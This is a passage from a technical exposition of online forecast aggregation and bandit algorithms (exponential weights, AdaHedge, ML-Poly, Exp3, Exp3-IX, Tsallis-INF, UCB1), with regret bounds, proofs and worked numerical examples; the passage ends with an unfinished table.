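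The gain comes from the curvature of the loss. Suppose one member always forecasts 0, another always forecasts 1, and a fair coin toss decides whether the outcome is 0 or 1. Under absolute error, every forecast between 0 and 1 has an expected loss of 0.5 per round, or 50 over 100 rounds. The luckier member loses about 46 on average, so some regret is unavoidable, and it grows like $\sqrt T$. Under squared error, each member loses the same amount as before, but a steady forecast of 0.5 loses only 0.25 per round, or 25 in total. When members disagree enough for luck to matter, their average is also much better than a randomly chosen member. Absolute error is linear on each side of the outcome, so averaging gives no such benefit when all the members err in the same direction.

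Constant bounds of this kind go back to Vovk's Aggregating Algorithm, which computes the same kind of weights but merges the forecasts by a nonlinear formula. For yes-or-no outcomes coded as 1 and 0, *Online Aggregation of Probability Forecasts with Confidence* (2021) gives it as

$$\hat y_t=\frac12-\frac1{2\eta}\ln\frac{\sum_i w_{i,t}\,e^{-\eta x_{i,t}^2}}{\sum_i w_{i,t}\,e^{-\eta(1-x_{i,t})^2}}.$$

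This formula permits η = 2, which lowers the bound to ½ ln K, or 1.2 for ten members. Its forecasts are often close to the ordinary weighted average. For example, two equally weighted members at 0.2 and 0.6 give 0.415 instead of 0.4. Kivinen and Warmuth (1999) analysed the simpler algorithm, which keeps Vovk's weights but takes the ordinary weighted average, and has the 2 ln K bound. *Exp-Concavity of Proper Composite Losses* (2018) describes the resulting increase in the bound as a small constant factor, which is 4 here.

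Logarithmic loss, the usual score for probability forecasts, is exp-concave like squared error, for η up to 1 (*Efficient Tracking of Large Classes of Experts*, 2011). At η = 1, exponential weights is the same calculation as Bayes' rule with equal prior probabilities on the members, and its regret is at most ln K.

### Competing with the best fixed combination

These bounds all compare the loss with that of the best single member, not the best fixed combination. Suppose one member is always 1 °C too warm and another always 3 °C too cold. Their squared errors are 1 and 9 every round, so exponential weights soon puts nearly all the weight on the warm member and loses about 1 per round. A fixed combination with weight 3/4 on the warm member and 1/4 on the cold one would have had no error.

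A small change to the input fixes this. In place of each member's own loss, the forecaster feeds the algorithm the slope of the mixture's loss times the member's forecast:

$$g_{i,t}=\ell'(\hat y_t,y_t)\,x_{i,t},\qquad\text{for squared error}\quad g_{i,t}=2(\hat y_t-y_t)\,x_{i,t}.$$

If the mixture was too warm, the slope is positive and the colder members gain weight, even if their own errors were larger. Suppose the outcome is 20 °C and two members, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, forecast 21 °C and 17 °C. The mixture is 20.6 °C, so the slope is 1.2, and multiplying it by each forecast gives 25.2 and 20.4. Weight correctly moves to the cold member, since the ideal weights are 0.75 and 0.25. Using the members' own losses would have moved weight to the warm member, because its error was smaller.

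The guarantee follows from the tangent inequality used for Jensen. For any fixed combination q,

$$\ell(\hat y_t,y_t)-\ell\Big(\sum_i q_i x_{i,t},\,y_t\Big)\;\le\;\sum_i w_{i,t}\,g_{i,t}-\sum_i q_i\,g_{i,t}.$$

The right-hand side is linear in q, so its total over the rounds is a weighted average of the regrets against single members, measured in the figures g. A bound that holds against every member therefore also holds against every combination. This is called the gradient trick. *Exponentiated Gradient versus Gradient Descent for Linear Predictors* (Kivinen and Warmuth, 1997) studies an early algorithm of this form, which puts the components of the gradient into the exponents of the weights.

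The drawback is a looser bound. With forecasts and outcomes between 0 and 1, the figures g for squared error can span an interval of length 2 in a round, so the bound doubles to $\sqrt{2T\ln K}$, or 68 for ten members and 1,000 rounds. The figures are also linear and so have no curvature, which means this argument no longer gives the constant bound of 4.6. Using g is worthwhile when the best combination beats the best member by more than the extra regret per round, which a forecaster usually can't know in advance. For Pfitzner and colleagues, it reduced the root mean squared error of exponential weights from 1.27 °C to 1.25 °C, compared with 1.23 °C for the best fixed combination.

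Again, a method's name doesn't reliably show which version a paper uses. Zhang, Wen and colleagues (2023), in *OneNet*, combine two neural-network forecasters with what they call exponentiated gradient descent, but their formula uses each member's own squared error. They state a bound of $\sqrt{2T\ln K}$ against the best "decision". This bound holds if a decision means choosing one member, but not if it includes mixtures, because with the warm and cold members above, the regret against the three-to-one mixture grows in proportion to T.

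### Learning rates that tune themselves

The formula for η needs T, but the operators of a forecasting service seldom know how long it will run. The doubling trick sets η for a short run, then restarts with η set for a run twice as long whenever a run ends. A smoother method is to decrease the rate over time as $\eta_t=\sqrt{4\ln K/t}$. *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi* (2010) proves that this gives a regret of at most $\sqrt{T\ln K}$ for every T, which is √2 times the bound when T is known in advance.

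A rate set for the worst case may also be far too cautious for ordinary data. AdaHedge, by de Rooij and colleagues, sets it from what has happened so far. The proof above bounded the difference between the forecaster's loss and $-\frac1\eta\ln(W_t/W_{t-1})$ by its worst possible value, η/8. The forecaster can compute the actual difference after each round. Call it $\delta_t$ (the "mixability gap"). AdaHedge then uses

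$$\eta_t=\frac{\ln K}{\delta_1+\dots+\delta_{t-1}},$$

which keeps the two parts of the regret in balance. While the gaps stay small, the rate stays high. Multiplying all losses by a constant, or adding the same amount to every member's loss in a round, leaves the weights unchanged, so the forecaster needs neither T nor the range of the losses.

For losses between 0 and 1, AdaHedge's regret is at most

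$$2\sqrt{\frac{L^*(T-L^*)}{T}\ln K}+\frac{16}{3}\ln K+2.$$

With ten members and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 44 if the best member loses 0.01 per round on average, and 166 if it loses 0.5. The fixed rate's bound is 107 in both cases. In the six-day example, AdaHedge's rate is 4.1 on day 2 and still 2.3 on day 6, and its total loss of 2.75 is almost as bad as follow-the-leader's.

AdaHedge can also make the opposite mistake and lower its learning rate too far. De Rooij and colleagues ran it for 1,000 rounds on two members whose losses totalled 492 and 508. Early gaps lowered the rate, which evened out the weights and produced further gaps. AdaHedge had substantial regret, while follow-the-leader and a fixed rate of 1 had very little. When the final losses were 468 and 532, AdaHedge found the better member and its regret stopped growing. To fix the first case, they proposed FlipFlop,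 which alternates between AdaHedge and follow-the-leader. Its regret is at most 5.64 times follow-the-leader's, plus 4.64, and its worst-case bound is of the same order as AdaHedge's.

Other methods give each member a learning rate of its own. Gaillard, Stoltz and van Erven (2014), in *A Second-order Bound with Excess Losses*, base theirs on how far each member's loss has been from the forecaster's. ML-Poly, the simpler of their two algorithms, does without exponentials:

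$$w_{i,t}\propto\eta_{i,t-1}\,\max(R_{i,t-1},0),\qquad \eta_{i,t-1}=\frac{1}{1+\sum_{s<t}(\hat\ell_s-\ell_{i,s})^2}.$$

Here $R_{i,t-1}$ is the forecaster's regret against member i so far. Any member that the forecaster is beating gets no weight. In the six-day example, the plain average of day 1 loses more than A and less than B or C, so A gets all the weight on day 2 and keeps it through day 5. A member can regain weight later. For example, metaforecast's *Introduction to Dynamic Ensembles* fits ML-Poly with the gradient trick to seven neural networks. Two drop to zero weight after the first round, and one of the two is back at 12% three rounds later.

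ML-Prod, the other algorithm, multiplies weights by $1+\eta_i(\hat\ell_t-\ell_{i,t})$. Leaving aside smaller terms, its regret against member i is of order

$$\sqrt{\ln K\,\sum_t(\hat\ell_t-\ell_{i,t})^2}.$$

As the weights settle on the best member, the forecaster's loss approaches that member's and the sum stops growing. Gaillard and colleagues show that the expected regret stays below a constant of order ln K/α if the losses are independent from round to round and one member is better than every other by at least α on average. *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization and Applications to Contextual Search* (2026) notes that self-tuning adds a factor that can grow like ln ln T. At a million rounds, ln ln T is only 2.6.

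*Optimal learning with Bernstein Online Aggregation* (Wintenberger, 2014) presents BOA, which keeps the exponential form and adds a penalty for erratic members. With $r_{i,t}=\ell_{i,t}-\hat\ell_t$, the basic version multiplies each weight by $\exp(-\eta r_{i,t}-\eta^2r_{i,t}^2)$. At η = 0.5, a member whose loss alternates between 0.4 above and 0.4 below the forecaster's loses about 8% of its weight every two rounds, before rescaling, even though it is no worse on average. For independent data and squared error, Wintenberger proves that the excess error of the averaged BOA predictor shrinks like (ln K)/T with high probability, whereas ordinary exponential weights achieves that rate only on average. The self-tuning version gives each member its own learning rate and doesn't need T or the range of the losses.

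| Method | What the forecaster must know in advance | Regret bound, K = 10, T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential weights, fixed rate | T and the range of the losses | 34 |
| Exponential weights, falling rate | The range of the losses | 48 |
| AdaHedge | Nothing | 62 |
| ML-Poly | The range of the losses | 281 |

ML-Poly's figure is so high because its bound contains a factor of √K in place of √(ln K). It is even above the 215 for Exp3, which sees only a tenth of the losses. On the French temperatures, though, the bounds were a poor guide to the ranking. These are the root mean squared errors that Pfitzner and colleagues report, with a self-tuning rate for exponential weights as well:

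| Method | Own losses (°C) | Gradient trick (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential weights | 1.27 | 1.25 |
| BOA | 1.26 | 1.24 |
| ML-Prod | 1.31 | 1.25 |
| ML-Poly | 1.38 | 1.24 |

ML-Poly tied for first place with the gradient trick but did slightly worse than the best single member (1.37 °C) without it. The choice of input mattered more here than the choice of algorithm, since the differences in the right-hand column were almost never statistically significant.

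### Losses that depend on the past

Forecast errors tend to come in runs. A model that is too warm today will probably be too warm tomorrow. This affects the constant bounds for random losses, which usually assume independence from one round to the next. The bound of $\sqrt{T\ln K/2}$ still holds, because its proof made no assumption about where the losses come from.

Ballarin and colleagues, who apply their work to forecasting US GDP growth, extend such bounds to losses that are stationary and "φ-mixing". Losses are stationary if their probability distribution doesn't change over time, and φ-mixing if their dependence on the past fades as the gap in time grows. The theorems require this dependence to fade fast enough. If the best member's expected loss is lower than every other member's by at least Δ > 0, then the expected regret of follow-the-leader, and of exponential weights with the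 falling rate, stays below a constant that doesn't depend on T.

The constants are large. For ten members and a gap of Δ = 0.1, the bounds with independent losses are about 860 for follow-the-leader and 2,600 for exponential weights. With dependent losses, they start at about 5,000 and 6,500 and increase with the strength of the dependence. The ordinary bound of $\sqrt{T\ln K}$ doesn't reach 2,600 until T is about 2.9 million, or some 8,000 years of daily forecasts. The theorems are therefore useful mainly for showing that runs of similar errors don't, by themselves, make the regret grow forever.

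Stationarity, however, rules out a change in which member is best. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the difficulty such a change causes with two members over 100 rounds. The first loses 0 in each of the first 50 rounds and 1 in each of the last 50, and the second does the reverse. At η = 0.01 the first member's weight has risen only to 0.62 by the time of the change. At η = 1 it is almost 1 within a few rounds, but the first member then has a lead of 50, and the second needs all the remaining rounds to catch up. The forecaster loses about 50.5 in total. Each member also loses 50, so the regret is only 0.5, but a forecaster that switched members once, at the right moment, would have lost nothing. Fixed Share, a variant that returns a little weight to every member after each round, avoids most of this loss.

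## When only the chosen member's error is seen: Exp3

A forecaster who sees only the chosen member's loss can't compute exponential weights, because the formula requires every member's total loss. Exp3 uses the same formula but replaces each total with an estimate. In *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002) say the name is short for "exponential-weight algorithm for exploration and exploitation". Their motivating example is a sender who repeatedly picks a route through a communication network and learns only how that route performed.

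### One round

Every member starts with weight 1/K. Each round then has four steps:

1. Draw one member at random, using the weights $w_{i,t}$ as probabilities, and issue its forecast.
2. Observe that member's loss when the outcome arrives.
3. Divide the loss by the member's weight to get its estimated loss. Record an estimated loss of zero for every other member:
$$\tilde\ell_{i,t}=\begin{cases}\ell_{i,t}/w_{i,t}&\text{if the forecaster drew member } i,\\ 0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$
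4. Multiply each weight by $\exp(-\eta\tilde\ell_{i,t})$ and rescale the weights to sum to 1.

On day 1 of the six-day example, A lost 0.1, B lost 0.6 and C lost 0.4. Suppose η = 0.5 and the forecaster draws B. B's estimated loss is 0.6 divided by its 1/3 chance of being drawn, or 1.8, so its weight is multiplied by exp(−0.9) ≈ 0.41. After rescaling, the weights of A, B and C are 0.42, 0.17 and 0.42. A and C still have equal weights because the forecaster saw neither of their losses. The table shows all three possible draws.

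| Member drawn | Estimated loss | New weight of A | New weight of B | New weight of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| B | 1.8 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.42 |
| C | 1.2 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Average of the three | | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.33 |

Drawing A lowers its weight, even though A was the best member that day. In this form of Exp3, a draw can never raise the drawn member's weight, but it lowers a good member's weight less than a bad one's. Averaged over the three equally likely draws, the weights are almost the same as those (0.38, 0.30 and 0.33) that exponential weights would reach at the same learning rate after seeing all three losses.

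### Right on average, but noisy

Step 3 is importance weighting, as in the algorithm of Seldin and colleagues, but with only one member consulted. The estimate is right on average, since $w_{i,t}\cdot\ell_{i,t}/w_{i,t}=\ell_{i,t}$. Its variance is

$$\ell_{i,t}^2\,\frac{1-w_{i,t}}{w_{i,t}},$$

which grows without limit as the weight shrinks. For a loss of 0.6, the standard deviation of the estimate is 0.85 at a weight of 1/3, 1.8 at 0.1, 6 at 0.01 and 19 at 0.001. The estimates are therefore worst for the members that the forecaster has nearly given up on.

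### Proof of the bound

The proof follows the one for exponential weights, with estimated losses in place of true ones. Let $\tilde L_{i,t}$ be member i's total estimated loss and $W_t=\sum_i\exp(-\eta\tilde L_{i,t})$. The first half carries over unchanged, so for every member i

$$\ln\frac{W_T}{W_0}\;\ge\;-\eta\tilde L_{i,T}-\ln K.$$

Hoeffding's lemma doesn't help with the other half, because an estimated loss can be far above 1. The inequality $e^{-x}\le1-x+x^2/2$, which holds for every x ≥ 0, takes its place. Together with $\ln(1+z)\le z$ it gives

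$$\ln\frac{W_t}{W_{t-1}}\;\le\;-\eta\sum_i w_{i,t}\tilde\ell_{i,t}+\frac{\eta^2}{2}\sum_i w_{i,t}\tilde\ell_{i,t}^{\,2}.$$

Only the drawn member can have a non-zero estimate, so each sum has a single term. In the first sum the weight cancels and leaves the forecaster's own loss, $\hat\ell_t$. In the second it cancels only once and leaves $\ell^2/w$ for the drawn member. That can be enormous in a single round, but a small weight also makes the draw rare. The expected value over the draw is

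$$\sum_i w_{i,t}\cdot\frac{\ell_{i,t}^2}{w_{i,t}}=\sum_i\ell_{i,t}^2\;\le\;K.$$

The factor K enters only at this step. Under full information, the corresponding sum is $\sum_i w_{i,t}\ell_{i,t}^2$, which is at most 1 because it is a weighted average of numbers between 0 and 1.

Adding over the rounds, combining the two halves and taking expectations turns $\tilde L_{i,T}$ into the member's true total loss, and so

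$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\hat\ell_t\Big]-L_{i,T}\;\le\;\frac{\ln K}{\eta}+\frac{\eta KT}{2}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $\eta=\sqrt{2\ln K/(KT)}$, where it equals $\sqrt{2TK\ln K}$. For ten members and 1,000 rounds, this gives the bound of 215 in the comparison of feedback types. The learning rate is 0.021, less than a sixth of the 0.136 that suits full information, because the forecaster has to react more slowly when the error estimates are noisier.

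Auer and colleagues state the algorithm for rewards, and their bound of $2.63\sqrt{TK\ln K}$ comes to 399 here. Their version also draws a member uniformly at random in some rounds, about 12% of them here. With rewards, a draw raises a member's weight, so an early favourite could be drawn so often that a better member whose good results come later is rarely tried. If the algorithm uses losses instead, a draw lowers the member's weight and makes untried members more likely to be drawn, and the proof above needs no uniform draws. Anyone who programs Exp3 from a reward-based description should either keep the uniform draws or first convert each reward r to a loss of 1 − r.

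### What the adversary may know

The proof assumes that each round's losses are settled before the draw, since otherwise the estimates would not be right on average. It doesn't assume that the losses follow a probability distribution, that they are independent, or that one member stays best. As Sato and Ito (2025) explain in *Fast EXP3 Algorithms*, the adversary may set the next losses using knowledge of the algorithm and of past draws and observed losses, but can't know which member the forecaster is about to draw.

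The draw has to be random for the same reason. If the forecaster follows a deterministic rule, the adversary can predict each choice and give that member a loss of 1 and every other member 0. Over T rounds, the forecaster loses T. The members' losses also add up to T, so at least one of the K members loses no more than T/K. With ten members and 1,000 rounds, the regret is at least 900.

Neu (2015), in *Explore no more*, calls an adversary "oblivious" if it ignores the forecaster's earlier draws and "adaptive" if it may respond to them. The Exp3 bound covers the expected regret against an oblivious adversary, such as the weather, which doesn't depend on which model a forecaster consults. Against an adaptive adversary, such as traders who act on a published forecast, the bound covers only the pseudo-regret.

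### When the bound begins to mean something

The bound is uninformative until $\sqrt{2TK\ln K}$ falls below T, the largest possible regret. As Sato and Ito note, this requires T to be larger than 2K ln K, which is about 46 for ten members. For a ten-day record, the bound is 21.5, more than twice the largest possible regret. By then, Exp3 would have observed only ten of the hundred losses, and with nearly equal weights it would probably have left three or four members untried. With full information, the bound is below T by the second round.

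| Members | Bound falls below T after round | Below 0.1T after round | Below 0.05T after round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 659 | 2,636 |
| 5 | 16 | 1,609 | 6,437 |
| 10 | 46 | 4,605 | 18,420 |
| 30 | 204 | 20,407 | 81,628 |

The later columns matter more in practice because the members of a serious ensemble seldom differ by anywhere near 1. If the best and worst of ten members differ by 0.1 on average, even always choosing the worst would satisfy the bound until round 4,605, which is 12.6 years of daily forecasts.

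These figures also assume a learning rate chosen for a run of exactly that length. With the rate chosen for 1,000 rounds, the bound after t rounds is 107 + 0.107t, which exceeds t through round 120.

A forecaster who doesn't know T can let the rate fall as $\eta_t=\sqrt{\ln K/(Kt)}$. The bound is then $2\sqrt{TK\ln K}$, or 303 for ten members and 1,000 rounds, whereas the doubling trick gives 733. Sato and Ito warn against only multiplying the old weight by a factor for the latest loss. This leaves early losses at their old, higher rates, so they count for more than recent ones. The current rate must instead apply to each member's total estimated loss.

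Sato and Ito mainly make Exp3 faster. Ordinary Exp3 takes time proportional to K in each round, while their versions take time proportional to log K, or constant time on average, without changing the constant in the bound. The saving is negligible for ten members but could matter for a system that chooses among millions of candidates.

### How much better another algorithm could do

Auer and colleagues prove that for any algorithm, any T and any K of at least 2, some distribution of rewards makes the expected regret at least

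$$\frac{1}{20}\min\big\{\sqrt{KT},\,T\big\}.$$

For ten members and 1,000 rounds, this lower bound is only 5, far below the upper bound of 215. But both bounds grow at the same rate in T, and their growth in K differs only by a factor of √(ln K).

The lower bound arises because a small advantage is hard to detect from limited draws. Suppose there are ten members, each member's loss is a coin toss, and one coin is slightly better than the rest. In 1,000 rounds the forecaster must draw some members no more than 100 times, and the average of 100 tosses has a standard error of 0.05. The forecaster can therefore easily miss an advantage of that size, and missing it in every round gives an expected regret of 50. In general the standard error is of order $\sqrt{K/T}$, and missing an advantage of that size for T rounds gives a regret of order $\sqrt{KT}$.

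No adversary chooses the losses in this example, so the limit applies to random losses too. This doesn't contradict the far smaller regret, of order ln T, that other methods achieve for random losses, because those results apply when the members' distributions stay fixed as T grows, while here the better coin's advantage shrinks.

Gerchinovitz and Lattimore prove in *Refined Lower Bounds for Adversarial Bandits* that the problem is still hard in the worst case when only the chosen member's error is seen, even if one member is best in every round. With full information, a member that is strictly best in every round leads from the first round on, so even follow-the-leader has a regret of at most 1.

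A low total loss for the best member improves the regret bound, but only in very long runs. Pogodin and Lattimore (2019), in *On First-Order Bounds, Variance and Gap-Dependent Bounds for Adversarial Bandits*, give an algorithm whose bound grows like $\sqrt{KL^*}$, up to logarithms, where $L^*$ is that total loss. Suppose the best of ten members loses 0.01 per round. After 10,000 rounds, their bound is about 1,880, compared with 679 for Exp3. After a million rounds, it is slightly lower than Exp3's, at 6,400 against 6,800.

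### Why a single run can go badly wrong

All the Exp3 figures so far are averages over the forecaster's draws, and a single run can be much worse. Suppose two members forecast for 10,000 rounds, so η is 0.0083 and the bound on expected regret is 167. A has been the better member for some time, and B's weight has fallen to 0.001. The forecaster then draws B in a round when B loses 0.5, and records an estimated loss of 500 for B.

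This does no harm if A stays ahead. But if A deteriorates and begins to lose 0.5 more than B in every round, it must lose an extra 500 before the weights shift back. That delays the switch by about 1,000 rounds and adds about 500 to the forecaster's loss, three times the bound.

In the runs where the forecaster doesn't draw B, Exp3 records no loss for B and later returns to it sooner than B's true record justifies. Late and early switches balance over many runs, which keeps the expected regret low, but a forecaster who runs the system only once will see either a late switch or an early one.

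Auer and colleagues estimate the size of the problem for their version of Exp3. Its uniform draws keep every probability above a minimum, so the variance of one estimate is at most of order $\sqrt T$. Over $T$ rounds the variance adds up to at most order $T^{3/2}$, so the regret of one run might be as large as $T^{3/4}$. After 10,000 rounds, $T^{3/4}$ is 1,000, while $\sqrt T$ is 100.

The problem is worse without the uniform draws. Pogodin and Lattimore show that, for a large class of algorithms with standard importance weighting, the variance of the regret is typically of order $T^2$, the largest possible order for bounded losses. The standard deviation therefore grows in proportion to $T$, while the expected regret grows only like $\sqrt T$. They suspect that the severity of this problem "is not widely appreciated".

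### Two repairs: Exp3.P and Exp3-IX

Exp3.P, from the same paper by Auer and colleagues, keeps the uniform draws and adds a bonus to every member's estimated reward in every round, whether or not the forecaster drew that member. The bonus is inversely proportional to the member's probability, so a rarely drawn member gets large bonuses. These make its estimated total unlikely to fall below its true total, so the forecaster is unlikely to abandon a good member because of unlucky draws.

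The uniform draws are expensive when many members are poor, because the forecaster goes on consulting them however much it has learned. For ten members and 10,000 rounds, Exp3.P makes about 740 of them. Researchers widely believed that a bound for single runs required something of this kind, until Neu proved otherwise with a much smaller change. Exp3-IX (for "implicit exploration") is Exp3 with a constant γ added to the divisor:

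$$\tilde\ell_{i,t}=\frac{\ell_{i,t}}{w_{i,t}+\gamma}\ \text{ for the drawn member},\qquad \gamma=\frac{\eta}{2}.$$

For ten members and 10,000 rounds, γ is 0.0034. The effect on a loss of 0.6 is as follows.

| Weight of the drawn member | Exp3 estimate | Exp3-IX estimate | Exp3-IX estimate, averaged over draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6 | 5.8 | 0.58 |
| 0.01 | 60 | 45 | 0.45 |
| 0.001 | 600 | 137 | 0.14 |
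| 0.0001 | 6,000 | 172 | 0.02 |

The estimates are now too low on average, especially for members with little weight. Those members look better than they are, so the forecaster keeps trying them occasionally without a separate exploration rule.

The constant also limits how far a total can go wrong. For losses between 0 and 1,

$$\frac{\ell}{w+\gamma}\;\le\;\frac{1}{2\gamma}\ln\Big(1+\frac{2\gamma\ell}{w}\Big).$$

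Multiplying by 2γ, taking exponentials and averaging over the draw gives $\mathbb{E}[e^{2\gamma\tilde\ell}]\le1+2\gamma\ell\le e^{2\gamma\ell}$. Over the whole run, the expected value of $\exp(2\gamma(\tilde L_{i,T}-L_{i,T}))$ is therefore at most 1. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with a mean of at most 1 exceeds K/δ with probability at most δ/K. Adding up this risk over the K members shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

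$$\tilde L_{i,T}-L_{i,T}\;\le\;\frac{\ln(K/\delta)}{2\gamma}\quad\text{for every member } i.$$

With ten members, 10,000 rounds and δ = 0.05, the forecaster overstates no member's total by more than 781. In ordinary Exp3, a single draw of a member with a weight of 0.001 can add as much as 1,000 to that member's estimated total.

From this Neu derives a regret of at most

$$2\sqrt{2KT\ln K}+\Big(\sqrt{\frac{2KT}{\ln K}}+1\Big)\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

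with probability at least 1 − δ. The algorithm doesn't need to know δ, so the same run satisfies the bound at every level of confidence. The next table compares the guarantees for ten members and 10,000 rounds, with δ = 0.05 where it applies.

| Guarantee | Bound on regret | Per round |
|---|---|---|
| Exp3, expected regret | 679 | 0.07 |
| Exp3-IX, 95% of runs | 2,448 | 0.24 |
| Exp3.P, 95% of runs, best constant before Neu | 3,749 | 0.37 |
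| Exp3.P, 95% of runs, original analysis | 7,412 | 0.74 |

Guarding against a bad run thus makes the bound 3.6 times as large, even with the best of these methods. Part of that increase is unavoidable, since Gerchinovitz and Lattimore show that the recent high-probability bounds are close to the best possible.

Neu also compared the three algorithms in a simulation with ten members and a million rounds, repeated 50 times. Eight members had a mean loss of 0.5 throughout, and the ninth had 0.4. The tenth had 0.6 in the first half and 0.1 in the second. Exp3-IX did much better than Exp3.P over a wide range of learning rates, and after the tenth member's loss dropped, it was much less sensitive than Exp3 to the choice of rate.

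This is hard for any method that relies on totals over the whole past, because the tenth member takes a third of a million rounds after the change to catch up with the ninth's total. Exp3.S, a variant of Exp3, is designed for cases where the best member changes.

Exp3-IX is the safer default for a forecaster who has bandit feedback and will run the system once. It adds one constant to one line of Exp3's code, and the recommended value of that constant can be calculated from η.

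### Tsallis-INF: one method for random and adversarial losses

Exp3 is built for the worst case and gains little when the losses are well behaved. Zimmert and Seldin (2018), in *Tsallis-INF*, keep the importance weighting and change the formula that turns totals into weights:

$$w_{i,t}=\frac{4}{\eta_t^2\,(\tilde L_{i,t-1}-x)^2},\qquad \eta_t=\frac{2}{\sqrt t}.$$

The number x is below the smallest total and is chosen so that the weights sum to 1. The forecaster finds it in each round with a few steps of Newton's method, and doesn't need to know T. The name combines the Tsallis entropy, from which the weight formula is derived, with "implicitly normalized forecaster", because x has no explicit formula.

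Under this formula, a trailing member's weight falls as the inverse square of its deficit instead of exponentially. If at round 10,000 one member holds nearly all the weight and another trails it by an estimated 2,000, Tsallis-INF draws the trailing member about once in 440 rounds. Exp3, with the learning rate for ten members and 10,000 rounds, would draw it about once in 800,000.

For random losses, the square strikes the right balance between drawing a member often enough to avoid overlooking the best one and wasting rounds on worse ones. If a member's expected loss is higher than the best member's by Δ, its deficit after t rounds is about Δt, and the formula gives it a weight of about 1/(Δ²t). Each draw adds Δ to the regret on average, so the member adds about 1/(Δt) in round t and about (ln T)/Δ over all T rounds.

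Zimmert and Seldin prove two bounds on pseudo-regret that hold for the same algorithm with the same settings. Whatever the losses, it is at most $4\sqrt{KT}+1$. If one member is best and each other member i trails it by a fixed expected amount $\Delta_i$, the pseudo-regret is also at most

$$\sum_{i\ne i^*}\frac{4\ln T+12}{\Delta_i}$$

plus smaller terms, where $i^*$ is the best member. Both have the best possible rate of growth.

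The constants are less favourable. For ten members and 10,000 rounds, the first bound is 1,266, while the Exp3 bound for unknown T is 960. The first bound is the lower of the two only with 55 or more members. If the best of ten members leads all the others by 0.1, the second bound doesn't drop below the first until about round 190,000, or nearly 11 years of half-hourly forecasts. In simulations with random losses averaging about 0.5, though, the method had much lower regret than Exp3 and UCB1, a standard UCB method. Its regret was only slightly higher than that of Thompson sampling, which draws each member with the probability that it is the best one.

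The second bound requires only that the expected differences between the members' losses stay fixed, so every member can do worse in the storm season by the same expected amount. A few corrupted outcomes also have a limited effect on the bound. If a faulty sensor distorts the losses in five rounds by at most 1 each, the bound on the recorded losses rises by at most 10. If the best member changes, however, the condition fails and only the first bound holds.

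Both bounds are for pseudo-regret, so neither rules out a bad run. Zimmert and Seldin cite a proof by Auer and Chiang that no algorithm can have both the best possible pseudo-regret for random losses and the best possible high-probability bound against an adversary. A forecaster therefore has to decide which matters more. Tsallis-INF suits a system that makes many separate runs with stable gaps between members, while Exp3-IX suits a single run in which a large loss would be hard to accept.

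## Choosing a member by upper confidence bound

Exp3 draws members at random to guard against an adversary. If each member's losses instead vary around a fixed average, the forecaster doesn't need random draws and can pick the member with the best record, after allowing for how uncertain each record is. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002) presented the standard method for this, UCB1 (short for "upper confidence bound"), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*.

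The forecaster first picks every member once. After that, it always picks the member with the highest value of

$$\bar r_i+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_i}},$$

where $\bar r_i$ is the member's average reward so far, $n_i$ is the number of times the forecaster has picked it, and t is the number of rounds so far. A reward is 1 minus a loss, so this is the member with the lowest value of $\bar\ell_i-\sqrt{2\ln t/n_i}$, which can be called its optimistic loss.

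The square root term is the bonus, which shrinks each time the forecaster picks the member and grows slowly while the forecaster picks others. After 1,000 rounds, the bonus is 0.37 for a member picked 100 times and 1.18 for a member picked 10 times.

In the six-day example, the forecaster tries A, B and C on the first three days and loses 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. The optimistic losses then decide:

| Day | A | B | C | Pick | Loss |
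|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −1.38 | −0.98 | −1.08 | A | 0.8 |
| 5 | −0.73 | −1.17 | −1.27 | C | 0.4 |
| 6 | −0.82 | −1.29 | −0.87 | B | 0.2 |

The total is 2.4, only 0.1 more than B's, but this reflects little learning, because the bonuses are so large that UCB1 picks each member twice. With ten members picked equally often, the bonus exceeds 1, the whole range of the losses, for about the first 90 rounds.

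### Where the bonus comes from

The bonus comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average can stray. If a member's n losses are independent, lie between 0 and 1 and have the expected value μ, then

$$P(\bar\ell\ge\mu+a)\le e^{-2na^2},$$

and the same limit holds for an average that is too low by a. Setting the right-hand side to $t^{-4}$ and solving for a gives $a=\sqrt{2\ln t/n}$. After 100 rounds, the chance of an error that large in a given direction is at most one in 100 million.

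The proof uses this to count how often the forecaster can pick a worse member. Let member i's expected loss be higher than the best member's by $\Delta_i$. UCB1 can prefer i to the best member only if at least one of these is true:

- The best member's average loss is too high by at least its bonus.
- Member i's average loss is too low by at least its bonus.
- The gap $\Delta_i$ is smaller than twice i's bonus.

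Otherwise the best member's optimistic loss is below its expected loss, while i's is above that level, so UCB1 doesn't pick i.

The gap can be smaller than twice the bonus only while $n_i$ is below $8\ln t/\Delta_i^2$. The two kinds of misleading average each have a probability of at most $t^{-4}$ for any given pair of pick counts. There are at most $t^2$ such pairs in round t, so the total probability is at most $2/t^2$, and adding this up over all rounds gives π²/3, or about 3.3. On average, then, the forecaster picks i at most $8\ln T/\Delta_i^2+1+\pi^2/3$ times. Each pick adds $\Delta_i$ to the pseudo-regret, so

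$$\bar R_T\;\le\;8\sum_{i:\Delta_i>0}\frac{\ln T}{\Delta_i}+\Big(1+\frac{\pi^2}{3}\Big)\sum_i\Delta_i.$$

Lai and Robbins showed in 1985 that regret must grow at least logarithmically in this setting. They also found methods that achieve logarithmic regret in the long run, but those are hard to compute. Auer and colleagues proved that a simple rule achieves logarithmic regret for every number of rounds T.

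### How long the bound takes to become useful

For two members with a gap of 0.1 and 1,000 rounds, the bound is 8 × 6.91/0.1 + 0.4, or about 553. A forecaster who picked the worse member every time would have a pseudo-regret of only 100. The bound is smaller than the pseudo-regret of always picking the worse member only after about 7,100 rounds, or some 19 years of daily forecasts.

| Members | Gap between the best and each of the others | Bound beats the trivial figure after round | Years of daily forecasts |
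|---|---|---|---|
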